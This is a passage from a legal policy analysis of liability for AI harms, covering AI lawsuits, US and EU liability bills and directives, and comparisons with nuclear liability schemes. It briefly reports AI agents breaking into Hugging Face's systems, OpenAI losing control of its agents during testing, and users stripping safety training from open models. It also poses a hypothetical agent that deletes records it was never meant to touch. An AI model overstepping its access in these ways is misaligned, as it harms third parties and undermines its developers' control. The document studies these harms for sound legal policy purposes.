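The lawsuits since then mostly avoid these problems, because none of them is an ordinary claim for damages by a victim. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, the nonprofit that sued OpenAI in September, relies on California's Unfair Competition Law and says the incident diverted its own work and resources. According to Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, it alleges that OpenAI's staff caused the break-in knowingly or through wilful blindness. That allegation, if proved,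 would answer the objection about intent. The nonprofit wants an injunction, a court order forbidding OpenAI from causing unauthorised access again.

California's suit of 16 November adds a claim for public nuisance. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack entirely foreseeable and says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state wants OpenAI to return money that others lost and to pay $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each loss of control as one violation, 80 violations would cost each defendant $200,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. The total could be much larger if the court instead counted misleading statements to customers. OpenAI replies that it has investigated openly and strengthened its safeguards, and that the suit singles it out for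 a problem every major AI lab has found.

Anthropic's break-ins have attracted less litigation, but it is a defendant, along with OpenAI and three other companies, in the November suit to halt frontier development (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026).

### Stolen weights and an attack

Suppose thieves copy a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and a computer needs to run the model. They use them to shut down a hospital's computers, and a patient dies. This time the harm is physical, so the family does not face the problem of purely economic loss.

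Product liability would still not cover harm done with stolen model weights, because the developer never put the model into anyone's hands. Ramakrishnan lists theft among the exclusions. In a negligence case, the developer would argue that the thieves' crime was the real cause, but that would not excuse a developer that had left the weights poorly protected, because theft is the main danger that security exists to prevent.

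The family's case becomes much harder if the developer's security was good. A foreign intelligence service might defeat any protection a court could reasonably expect from a private company, and then the family would recover nothing under negligence. Strict liability would make the most difference here, and there is a precedent for it. In 1978 Alaska's highest court held a company strictly liable for storing explosives that thieves blew up to hide their theft, and did not accept the thieves' deliberate act as an excuse.

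A developer could reply that stored explosives can go off by accident, while stored weights do nothing until somebody runs them. That distinction seems fair for most present models, but it would be less persuasive for a model that could help an amateur kill thousands of people, because the chance of theft would be a large part of the danger of creating it.

The family would still have to prove causation under either rule. They would need evidence that the attackers used this particular model, and the developer could argue that the attackers would have done just as well with a model that anyone can download.

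### A freely released model altered by a criminal

Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download and modify. Ramakrishnan cites research showing that users can cheaply remove the safety training from such a model. After release, the developer can no longer monitor, correct or withdraw the model. A developer that knows this can foresee that a criminal might remove the safeguards and use the model for fraud or an attack.

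Foreseeability alone doesn't make the release negligent. A court would also consider its benefits, such as letting outside researchers study how the model works and making smaller companies less dependent on a few large developers. The court might also decide that the developer owed no duty to strangers harmed by a distant criminal. New York's highest court took that view of gun makers in 2001, when relatives of people killed with handguns sued them for negligent marketing.

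Under product liability, the developer would argue that it gave the model away and that the criminal changed it afterwards. Having given the model away is a better defense for a university than for a company that uses free models to attract paying customers. The argument about later changes is weaker in states that hold manufacturers responsible for changes they could foresee. A claim of strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities would probably fail too, because courts tend to attribute the dangerous activity to the user rather than the supplier.

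A case against xAI may show how far a user's wrongdoing protects a developer that keeps control of its model. Ashley St. Clair alleges that xAI's chatbot, Grok, altered photographs at users' request to show her in sexually explicit images. She sued xAI but not the users, and her claims include negligence and strict liability for defective design, according to National Law Review's *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies?* (2026). xAI could have blocked the requests as they arrived, which the publisher of a downloadable model could not do.

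In *Fault-Based Liability for Artificial Intelligence Torts*, Wu (2026) would exempt fully open-source models from liability if they are released non-commercially, while accepting that openness may make misuse more likely. The exemption would encourage useful research, but victims of misuse would bear some of the losses.

### The new European rules

A revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, will apply in the European Union from 9 December 2026. It defines software, including AI systems, as a product, while American courts are still debating whether software is one. It covers products that reach the market after that date, and older products stay under the 1985 rules. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can sue the importer or the manufacturer's European representative.

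As in American product liability, claimants must prove a defect and a causal link to their damage, but not carelessness. Three provisions make this easier:

- A claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to make the company disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets.
- The court must presume a defect if the company refuses to disclose that evidence, if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. It must presume causation if the product was defective and the damage is typical of that defect.
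- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The court then presumes it.

The company can rebut any of these presumptions. It also escapes liability if it never put the product on the market, or if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available while it controlled the product. Member states may remove this second defence for some types of product. The second defence could matter a lot for AI, because developers often discover dangerous behaviour only after release. But a company that keeps updating its software cannot easily argue that a defect arose after launch.

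Of the four cases, the directive would help most in the chatbot death. It covers death, injury and medically recognised psychological harm, and a family could obtain the company's test results. Hugging Face would get nothing, because only individuals can claim, data used for professional purposes isn't covered, and OpenAI had not put its research model on the market. The developer whose weights were stolen could use that last exemption too if it had never released the model.

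For open models, the directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. If a commercial developer's model was defective, a third party's contribution to the harm does not reduce the developer's liability to the victim. But someone who substantially modifies a product and then puts it on the market can become liable as its manufacturer. If a criminal did this, the victim would probably never find them, let alone collect any money.

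The directive takes effect through national laws, which member states must have in place by 9 December. Germany's cabinet approved its bill in December 2025. If a country misses the deadline, victims there generally cannot rely on the directive itself against a private company, though courts must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as they can.

The Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022. It would have helped victims who sue for negligence by allowing courts to order disclosure and creating a presumption that the defendant's fault caused the AI system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Each country's own law therefore still governs negligence claims over AI, including claims by companies like Hugging Face.

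### Would courts treat frontier AI as abnormally dangerous?

In 2024, Weil proposed extending the strict liability rule for dynamite to frontier AI. The proposal gained support after the July break-in, when *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, published in Tech Policy Press, compared advanced AI with blasting and nuclear waste.

Calo told Axios that courts are unlikely to hold AI developers strictly liable under current law, at least if they regard AI as socially useful. He expects that victims will have to prove negligence in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, which is difficult while the industry's norms are still developing. His point about usefulness is strongest in states that follow the older Restatement. Even there, usefulness doesn't rule out strict liability, because courts impose it on people who blast useful tunnels.

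A developer would also say that AI is now in common use. Weil's side can persuasively reply that many people use AI but very few companies train frontier models, just as many people drive through tunnels but few blast them. The condition about reasonable care is harder for Weil's side to meet. Weil can point out that no known method makes these systems reliably safe. But the incidents so far involved errors that better monitoring might have caught, and a judge who has seen only those incidents could reasonably conclude that negligence law is enough.

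Henderson (2026), in *Rethinking Robot Liability*, opposes strict liability for all AI harms for three reasons. AI activities differ too much for a single rule, since an AI-enabled treadmill is far less dangerous than a demolition robot. Negligence and product liability have long adapted to new technology. He also argues that no theory of tort law could justify one system for harm caused by AI and another for all other harm.

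The first reason is a convincing argument against a blanket rule, but it doesn't apply to Weil's proposal, which would not cover the treadmill. The third also works only against a blanket rule, because the law already treats blasting differently from digging and could single out frontier AI on the same grounds. The real disagreement is over the second. Negligence may adapt well to chatbots, but the family in the hospital case would still get nothing if the developer's security had been reasonable. Henderson himself favours specific legislation where an AI activity could cause a catastrophe, and insurance for some losses that tort law doesn't cover.

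Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, also distrusts special legislation. He argues that lawmakers cannot predict how a technology will develop, that large companies will shape the rules in their own favour, and that judges should adapt general principles case by case. Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities is one of those general principles, so his argument doesn't rule out Weil's approach. But judges can extend it only when somebody brings a suitable case, normally after the harm has happened.

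## The choices in designing a strict liability rule for AI

A legislature can impose strict liability by statute without waiting for a suitable case, but it must then decide who pays, for which systems and which harms, and what defences to allow. Tsalidis's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act, sets rules on most of these points. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, published it in July 2026 as a model bill for US states. The *AI LEAD Act*, a US Senate bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, sets different rules on many of the same points.

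### Who pays

Economists often want to put liability on the least-cost avoider, the party that can prevent the harm most cheaply. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed the idea in 1970. If that party must pay for accidents, it will take the cheap precaution. Any other party would spend more to prevent the same harm, or would let it happen.

Suppose 100,000 businesses use the same agent to tidy up their files. Every year, 50 of them carelessly give it access to records they share with a supplier, and the agent deletes those records. Each accident costs the supplier $200,000. The developer could make the agent ask before deleting anything, or each business could check what the agent has access to, which would cost $50 in staff time.

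| Precaution | Yearly cost of precaution | Accidents left | Total yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 50 | $10 million |
| The agent asks before deleting | $1 million | 10 | $3 million |
| Every user checks the agent's access | $5 million | 5 | $6 million |
| Both | $6 million | 1 | $6.2 million |

The developer is the least-cost avoider here, even though the users were the careless ones. Any one of the 50 could have prevented the accident for $50, but nobody knows in advance who those 50 will be, so all 100,000 users would have to do the check.

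If the law made users liable instead, each would spend the $50. They would do better to pay $10 more for an agent that asks first, but few know how often a particular agent makes this mistake. A small business may also be unable to pay a supplier $200,000.

The answer changes if a user switches off the confirmation step. The developer has already taken its precaution, and the user could prevent the accident simply by leaving the step on. Eastland (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that both the developer and the user shape how a model behaves. Deployers may also know things that the developer doesn't. A hospital that uses a general-purpose model to suggest drug doses can see the patient's records and have a pharmacist check the suggested dose.

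The ARCH Act would impose strict liability only on developers. It would exempt deployers, cloud companies, users and universities, though victims could still sue them for negligence. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) argues that developers use contracts to push liability onto smaller firms, which can do little to test or fix the model. The bill would void any contract that makes someone else cover a developer's liability under the Act.

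If several developers contributed to a model, they would be jointly and severally liable, so a victim could collect the full amount from any one of them, and that developer could then recover shares from the others. But the bill gives a developer no such claim against a deployer. If an electricity company disabled every safeguard, let an AI agent run its grid and blacked out a city, the developer could owe all the damages and would have to rely on other state law to recover any share from the company.

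The AI LEAD Act treats a deployer as a developer if it substantially modifies the system or intentionally misuses it. The careless businesses in the example did neither. A deployer can also be held liable in place of a developer that is insolvent or beyond the reach of US courts, which gives deployers a reason to buy from suppliers that can pay. But this rule would be harsh on a clinic whose software came from a start-up that later went bankrupt, because the clinic may have had no way to find the flaw. The clinic could claim the money back from the start-up, but a bankrupt company is unlikely to have it.

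### Which systems the rule covers

Computing power is the easiest test to apply before a launch. The ARCH Act covers developers that have carried out a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations, though each state could change that number. To be covered, a developer must also control a model that can perform at least two kinds of cognitive task and is capable of causing a catastrophe. These conditions exclude most start-ups and university laboratories.

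However, computing power measures the size of the training run rather than the danger of the model. As training methods improve, a company can train an equally capable model with fewer operations, so a specialist firm might build a very dangerous model without reaching the threshold.

The Future of Life Institute's summary presents 10²⁶ operations as a test for each model, but the bill applies it to the developer. After one training run that large, the bill would therefore also cover the developer's smaller models, if they were dangerous enough. The bill's version seems better, because large developers can also build dangerous models with less compute.

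A capability test tracks the actual risk more closely, but it is harder to apply in advance. It will be obvious after a catastrophe that the model was capable of causing one, but before then a developer might not know whether the law applies to its model or how much insurance to buy. The developer would at least have a reason to find out whether its model meets the test.

A legislature can also define coverage by what the system does, such as hacking or giving medical advice. The AI LEAD Act's definition is much broader. It covers almost any software that uses an algorithm to help make predictions or decisions, which might include a spreadsheet that ranks loan applicants. That breadth is tolerable in a bill that mostly requires proof of carelessness or a defect. A strict liability rule with the same definition would face Henderson's objection about treadmills and demolition robots.

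### Which harms count

The narrowest option is to cover only physical harm. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, recommended strict liability for developers and deployers when an AI-related cyber incident causes death or serious injury, according to LaCasse in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*. Hugging Face would not be compensated under that rule. For other losses, Ohm suggested giving victims a right to sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

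The AI LEAD Act covers financial and reputational injury and mental anguish as well as physical harm. It is hard to decide which financial injuries a liability rule should cover. If an agent disables a payment network for a day, thousands of shops lose sales and their suppliers lose orders. Much of this isn't a loss to society, because customers go to another shop or come back the next day. A reasonable compromise would be to cover the repair costs of any company whose systems the agent enters, but not the lost sales of everyone who depends on that company.

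Even the AI LEAD Act might not help Hugging Face. It refers to harm to businesses, but it lists only individuals, classes of individuals and attorneys general as able to sue. Its tests for a defective product are also tied to the time of sale or distribution, and OpenAI was using its models internally.

The ARCH Act applies only above a catastrophe threshold. A developer would be strictly liable if its models caused any of the following:

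- the deaths of 100 or more people;
- substantial injury or illness to 500 or more people;
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure;
- more than $1 billion of property damage.

A threshold keeps strict liability from applying to ordinary chatbot errors, where Ramakrishnan worries that it would make models refuse too many useful requests. But it also makes a victim's rights depend on how much harm other people suffered. With a threshold of 100 deaths, the families of 99 people killed in an accident would have to prove negligence or a defect, but if one more person died, none of the families would have to.

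The ARCH Act also adds up deaths from all of a developer's models over any 12 months. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users might contribute to 100 deaths in a year through bad medical advice, even if it saved many more people. The developer would be strictly liable for these deaths as a catastrophe, though they look like an ordinary product safety problem. The first family to sue would also have to find evidence about 99 other deaths, probably from the developer's own records.

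A more basic drawback is that the threshold reserves strict liability for the largest accidents, which a developer is least likely to be able to pay for. A break-in that costs $2 million would fall below the threshold, though any large developer could pay that bill and would learn something from it.

### Which defences to allow

The argument for a misuse defence is that developers can't control what criminals do. According to The Fulcrum, the White House's policy framework would not hold developers responsible for misuse by third parties. But misuse is often the danger that makes a model worth regulating. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, a complete misuse defence would remove the developer's liability for the harm that matters most. In a statement to US senators, the Institute for Law & AI warned that existing law already does too little to deter malicious use.

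The AI LEAD Act takes a middle position: a developer would be liable if its product was unreasonably dangerous when people used or misused it in a foreseeable way. The ARCH Act has no general misuse defence. If foreign spies got past a model's safeguards with a trick nobody had seen before and caused a catastrophe, the developer would be liable under the ARCH Act, but under the AI LEAD Act it could argue that the misuse was unforeseeable.

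Changes that others make to a model raise a similar problem. The AI LEAD Act excuses a developer from strict liability only if the sole cause of the harm was a substantial modification that the developer had neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated. A developer whose model was already defective would therefore remain liable if someone else made it worse.

The ARCH Act extends liability further, to the developers of any model from which the harmful one derives, including by distillation (training a new model on an existing model's answers). A rival could distil a model without permission, using far fewer than 10²⁶ operations. If the copy caused a catastrophe, the rival might be exempt while the original developer paid all the damages. The bill excludes contributions too remote for any reasonable judge or jury to treat as a legal cause, and a court could apply that exception here. It would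 be better to exclude unauthorised copying explicitly, unless the developer had made it easy.

The remaining defence is that nobody could have known about the danger. Allowing it would remove much of the incentive for safety research that distinguishes strict liability from negligence, though the argument for it is fairness. A developer would owe nothing for harm from a danger it had never looked for, as long as nobody else had found it either.

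The AI LEAD Act is unclear about whether developers are strictly liable for unforeseeable harms. One provision holds a developer strictly liable for a defective product even if the developer "exercised all possible care". Another requires anyone who alleges an unreasonably dangerous design to prove that a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk, unless the design was manifestly unreasonable. The cross-references don't make clear whether the second provision limits the first. If it does, a victim of a truly new kind of failure would probably lose.

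The bill is clearer about surprising abilities. Its definition of a product's design includes "unexpected skills or behaviors", so a developer could not argue that an unexpected ability to hack was not part of the design.

### How victims prove causation

The Future of Life Institute defends the ARCH Act partly by arguing that victims can't prove what they can't see. The bill solves only part of that problem. It removes the need to prove negligence or a defect, but it contains no presumption of causation and no duty to keep records.

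The institute's companion bill, Tsalidis's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), would make developers keep test results, logs and incident reports for at least six years. If a developer failed to produce them, a court could assume that the model was defective, but not that it caused the harm. A legislature could extend the assumption to causation, which would make it harder for a developer with missing logs to deny that an attack came from its agents.

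In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and Sonsayar (2025) likewise argue that secrecy at AI developers makes liability hard to establish. They propose safety documentation that draws on practice in nuclear energy, aviation software and healthcare.

The AI LEAD Act would let a court infer that a defect caused the harm, without proof of the specific defect, if defects usually cause that kind of accident. This would help a customer whose database was wiped by an agent during a routine task. It would do much less for the victims of a biological attack whose perpetrator had consulted a chatbot, several textbooks and a former colleague. The victims would have to show that the chatbot made a difference, and even complete records from the developer could not show what the attacker would have managed without it.

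### Whether to cap damages

A cap on liability makes the most a developer could owe predictable, so insurers are more willing to cover it and developers are less likely to abandon useful projects. Nuclear law has long combined caps with strict liability.

A cap on damages weakens deterrence. In the earlier example, $5 million of testing cuts the chance of a $1 billion accident from 2% to 1%. With a $400 million cap, testing would save the developer only $4 million in expected damages, so the developer would skip the tests. Neither the ARCH Act nor the AI LEAD Act caps compensation. The ARCH Act does set a limit of $5 million per violation on the penalties a state attorney general can seek, except when the harm involves critical infrastructure.

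Even without a cap on liability, a developer can pay only what its assets allow. A cap well above those assets would therefore change little, while one below them would reduce both deterrence and compensation. The main reason to accept a cap that low is to get something in return, such as guaranteed insurance.

### How to treat open-weight models

A legislature could apply the same rule to developers that publish their models' weights as to other developers, since a victim's injury is no smaller when the model is free. The Future of Life Institute favoured this in Europe. In *FLI Position on adapting Non-Contractual Civil Liability Rules to Artificial Intelligence*, Fernandez (2023) called for strict liability for general-purpose systems and for including non-commercial open-source ones. But such a rule could stop a developer from releasing weights even when the benefits outweigh the risks.

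The ARCH Act would instead hold the developer strictly liable only for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes that any version of the model causes within five years of release. A time limit makes sense because the developer can't recall old copies, and after five years criminals will probably have something better. But a model that helps people make a pathogen is still dangerous after five years.

These limits could also give developers a reason to publish weights. A company that keeps its model on its own servers has no five-year limit on its liability, even though it can monitor users and shut the model down. The bill does not make clear whether an open-weight developer could still be liable under the general rule after five years, and a legislature adopting the bill would need to settle this.

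Under the companion product liability bill, a change to a model does not count as a substantial alteration if the developer knew, or should have known, that releasing the model would make the change possible. Since it is well known that users can remove safety training, a developer would find it hard to avoid liability by blaming the person who did so.

### Which proposals are truly strict

The ARCH Act clearly imposes strict liability in the full sense, and the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act seems to do so too. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the CLAIM Act on 7 October 2026, according to Targeted News Service. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the draft would make developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. *Democrat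 rolls out AI liability proposal* (Nicholas Wu, Semafor, 2026) adds that it would make it easier for third parties to sue, a focus that fits the economic argument well.

The AI LEAD Act is mainly a product liability bill. A victim could win by proving carelessness in the design or warnings, a broken promise about the product, or an unreasonably dangerous defect. Only the last of these claims is strict. *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025), from Senator Josh Hawley's office, compares the bill to letting parents sue the maker of a defective toy car. Drug & Device Law Blog (2025) criticises the bill for relying on findings about chatbot deaths when no court had yet established liability for one. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argues that it would set American AI back.

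The *AI LEAD Act* would also cover harm that occurred before its enactment, according to Durbin and Hawley's summary. This could help families that are already suing, but it can't deter past conduct.

Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft Trump America AI Act, released on 18 March 2026, includes similar liability rules among many other provisions in its nearly 300 pages. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026), the draft would allow claims for negligence, strict liability and breach of warranty. As in the AI LEAD Act, deployers that substantially modify or intentionally misuse a system would count as developers. The draft also adds a separate duty of care for chatbots that applies only to foreseeable harm.

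The AI Agent Accountability Act, from Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, is not a strict liability bill. Accounts of its test for developers differ. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes liability for reckless design, while Stanciuc refers to a failure to put reasonable limits on a model's hacking skills, which is closer to negligence.

A Taiwanese news report by 葉 (2026), *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, also describes a test of reasonable safeguards for developers that knew or should have known that their agent could hack. For businesses and people that operate agents, the test would involve knowledge and recklessness. According to the report, the bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and create both civil and criminal liability.

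| Proposal | Status | What the developer's liability turns on | Systems | Harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARCH Act | Model bill, July 2026 | Harm alone | Frontier models | Catastrophes only |
| CLAIM Act | Discussion draft, October 2026 | Harm, even with reasonable care | AI agents | Includes harm to third parties |
| AI LEAD Act | Senate bill, September 2025 | Carelessness, broken warranty or defect | Almost all AI | Physical, financial, reputational and psychological |
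| Trump America AI Act | Discussion draft, March 2026 | Carelessness, broken warranty or defect, plus a chatbot duty of care | AI systems generally | Physical, financial, reputational and psychological |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Senate proposal, October 2026 | Recklessness or lack of reasonable safeguards, depending on the account | AI agents | Hacking |

Reports also differ on whether Hawley and Murphy have formally introduced their bill. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, wrote on 1 October that they had, while LaCasse wrote a day later that they planned to. The AI LEAD Act has been in the Senate for longer, but the only enacted law listed in Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), last updated on 3 August, was one on intimate images published without consent.

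A victim may get more from a weaker proposal than from the strictest one. Hugging Face's losses are far below the ARCH Act's threshold, so that bill would give it nothing. The Hawley-Murphy bill could let it claim for financial loss without proving that anyone at OpenAI intended the break-in. If liability depends on whether OpenAI had reasonable safeguards, the missing checks on its test environment would be strong evidence against it. Recklessness would be harder to prove.

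### Immunity in return for safety reports

Some lawmakers want to reduce developers' liability instead, if they disclose how their systems work. A 2026 Illinois bill, SB 3444, would protect the developer of a frontier model from liability for critical harms, such as 100 deaths or $1 billion of property damage, if the developer had published safety and transparency reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it.

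The Illinois bill has thresholds close to those in the ARCH Act but the opposite effect. If a model caused 100 deaths, the ARCH Act would make its developer pay even if the developer had been careful, whereas under the Illinois bill even a careless developer would owe nothing unless it had been reckless.

Supporters of this kind of immunity can point out that published reports help people before anyone is hurt, whereas evidence from a lawsuit comes out years later. Developers would also know in advance what they had to do, which could stop some from withdrawing a useful model for fear of one enormous judgment.

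The main objection is that publishing a report is much cheaper than making a model safe. Suppose the report costs $200,000. The developer in the earlier example could publish it, do just enough testing to avoid a finding of recklessness, and save most of the $5 million that proper testing would cost. Victims would bear the extra risk. An independent audit would be a better condition than the developer's own report, but auditors whom the developer chooses and pays have a reason to be lenient. Neither condition would reward a developer for finding precautions beyond those it requires.

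The federal RISE Act, a 2025 bill from Senator Cynthia Lummis, would give AI developers a narrower immunity. It would cover errors that arise when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use AI in their work, if the developer had published specified information about the product. A patient harmed by such an error could still sue the doctor. The immunity would not cover recklessness, and the bill's text on congress.wiki also excludes claims based on fraud or knowing misrepresentation.

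Making the doctor liable instead of the developer makes sense if the doctor is the least-cost avoider, for example when a model suggests a dose that any doctor would recognise as dangerous. It makes less sense if the model makes the same subtle error for 10,000 doctors, because the developer could correct it once for all of them. A safe harbour that covered only punitive damages would avoid most of this problem. It would still reward disclosure and independent audits, and victims would keep their claims for compensation.

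## How liability works in nuclear power, oil and vaccines

Lawmakers have already made most of these choices for nuclear power, offshore oil and childhood vaccines. In each case they feared that ordinary tort law would leave victims unpaid, drive useful companies out of business, or both. The table compares what they chose.

| | US nuclear power | Japanese nuclear power | US offshore oil | US childhood vaccines |
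|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is liable | In effect, the plant's operator | The operator alone | The company that leases the seabed | Usually nobody; a federal fund pays |
| Standard | Strict after a major accident | Strict | Strict | No need to prove fault |
| Limit | About $16.3 billion per accident | None | None for cleanup; $75 million for other damages in 2010, with exceptions | Medical costs and lost earnings, plus up to $250,000 for pain and suffering |
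| Who pays first | Private insurers | Insurers or the state, up to ¥120 billion per site | The oil company | The fund |
| Who pays the rest | All other operators, then perhaps Congress | The operator, with state support | An industry-financed fund, up to its own limit | Nobody |

### Price-Anderson and the nuclear conventions

In the 1950s, American insurers would cover a nuclear power plant for only $60 million, and electricity companies did not want to risk everything they owned on a new technology. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 promised $500 million of government money on top of the insurance and capped liability at the total. Congress later replaced most of the government's promise with payments from the industry.

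The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, gives the current sums in NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. After an accident, the money would come from these sources in turn:

1. The operator's insurers pay the first $500 million. Operators buy this cover from a single pool of insurance companies, for an average of about $1.5 million a year per site.
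2. If the harm is greater, every operator in the country pays an equal share of the excess for each of its reactors, up to $158 million per reactor. With 95 reactors in the scheme, that makes about $15 billion.
3. If a court finds that this may not be enough, each operator adds up to 5%, or $7.9 million per reactor.
4. Beyond that, Congress has committed itself to deciding whether victims need more help, but not to paying them.

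The Congressional Research Service (2025) calls the payments in the second step "retrospective premiums", because operators owe them only after an accident. Operators can spread them over several years, paying at most about $25 million per reactor each year.

Suppose an accident at a company with one reactor does $10 billion of harm. Insurers pay $500 million, and reactor companies share the other $9.5 billion at $100 million per reactor. The company that caused the accident pays the same as any other one-reactor company, even one with a perfect record, so its share of the damages gives it very little reason to be careful.

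A nuclear operator has a strong reason to be careful because a meltdown would destroy its reactor, which is worth billions of dollars. The other operators also have a reason to press it to be careful, since they would share the bill for damage to others.

Victims of an American nuclear accident can sue anyone who contributed to it, including the company that built the reactor, but the operator's insurance and the pooled payments cover whoever is found liable. State law normally sets the standard of liability. If the NRC declares an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", however, defendants lose most of their defences, including that they took reasonable care, which makes them strictly liable.

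The NRC did not declare the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence". Even so, insurance adjusters were already handing out money for living expenses when the governor recommended that pregnant women and families with young children leave the area. The insurers later paid more than 600 people and families for lost wages and settled a class action over economic losses. According to the NRC, claims and legal costs came to about $71 million, and the last case ended in 2003. That was about half of the $140 million of insurance then available, so operators did not have to make the pooled payments. They have never had to make them, so nobody knows how smoothly the scheme would collect $15 billion.

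Most other countries with nuclear power follow international conventions, the oldest being the Paris Convention of 1960 and the Vienna Convention of 1963. These use a stronger form of liability channelling, which places all legal responsibility for an accident on the operator. The operator is strictly liable, and victims cannot sue the reactor's builder. The operator must carry insurance or other security, and courts in the country where the accident happened normally hear all the claims. Under the updated Paris system, the operator covers at least €700 million, its government brings the total to €1.2 billion, and the member countries together bring it to €1.5 billion. The United States belongs to a newer convention that would add only about $57 million after an American accident.

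Kierans and colleagues consider nuclear power the closest parallel to frontier AI, though they accept that the sources and likelihood of an AI catastrophe are less clear. The main attraction of the nuclear liability scheme is that victims get money quickly without having to find out who was careless. Several of its other strengths would not carry over to AI.

A reactor owner's strongest reason to take care is that an accident would damage its own plant. An AI developer lacks that reason, because an agent that shuts down a hospital does no damage to the developer's data centres. There are also far fewer frontier developers than reactors to share the cost of a disaster. Five developers would have to pay $3 billion each to raise what the owners of 95 reactors can. Finally, a reactor stays in one place under one licensed operator, whereas thousands of strangers may be running copies of a downloadable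 model.

A pool for AI developers should therefore charge the company that caused the harm more than its competitors, for instance by making it pay a large first share of the damages itself.

### Japan's unlimited liability and Fukushima

Japan's law of 1961 also makes the operator strictly and exclusively liable, but it sets no upper limit on that liability. Operators must arrange ¥120 billion of cover for each large site. Private insurers cover most accidents, and the state covers earthquakes and tsunamis for a fee. The law exempts operators from liability for a natural disaster "of an exceptional character", but the government decided that the magnitude 9.0 earthquake of March 2011, whose tsunami led to three meltdowns at Fukushima Daiichi, did not qualify.

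The plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), has received ¥188.9 billion from the state under these contracts, according to TEPCO's *Financial Assistance from the Nuclear Damage Compensation and Decommissioning Facilitation Corporation* (2026). By March 2026 it had paid ¥11.68 trillion in compensation, about 62 times as much, according to 日本時事新聞's *東電の賠償に充てた国の資金、回収は最短2050年度 株価が今のままなら15年延びる 検査院* (2026), which cites a November report by Japan's Board of Audit. That is roughly $80 billion at mid-2025 exchange rates, five times the American limit. About two-thirds went to evacuees, businesses and other victims, and the rest to decontamination and the storage of contaminated soil. TEPCO's estimate of the final bill has risen with nearly every business plan and is now ¥13.76 trillion.

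TEPCO could not have paid this alone. In 2011 the government set up a public corporation to support it, and in 2012 that corporation took control of TEPCO by buying ¥1 trillion of its shares. The money for victims reaches them in several steps:

1. The state gives the corporation special bonds, up to ¥15.4 trillion in all, and borrows from banks to redeem them when TEPCO needs cash.
2. The corporation passes the money to TEPCO, which pays the victims.
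3. All nuclear operators pay the corporation a yearly contribution, currently ¥194.6 billion in total, of which TEPCO pays ¥67.5 billion.
4. TEPCO pays an extra contribution that depends on its finances. This was zero for the 2022 financial year, when it made a loss, and ¥40 billion for 2025.
5. The corporation is supposed to sell its TEPCO shares for ¥4 trillion, which would require a price of ¥1,500 each. In the 2025 financial year they traded at an average of ¥615.

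The Board of Audit calculates that the state would recover its money by 2050 if everything goes to plan, and by 2065 if the share price and TEPCO's extra contribution stay where they are. In its four scenarios, TEPCO's contributions total ¥4.5 trillion to ¥6.6 trillion, or 29% to 43% of the ¥15.4 trillion. Other operators, future buyers of the shares and public funds would cover most of the rest. The calculation leaves out the interest, which the state pays and which would be about ¥102 billion a year at the March 2026 rate.

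Fukushima's victims have received far more than Price-Anderson would guarantee, but mainly because the state chose to keep TEPCO in business. Some have sued TEPCO and the state for more. In September 2026, the Osaka District Court ordered TEPCO to pay a total of about ¥90 million to some of the 221 evacuees in one case, who had sought ¥2.9 billion. It rejected their claim against the state because it thought stricter regulation was unlikely to have prevented the accident (张, 2026, *日本一法院判决东电赔偿福岛核事故避难者*).

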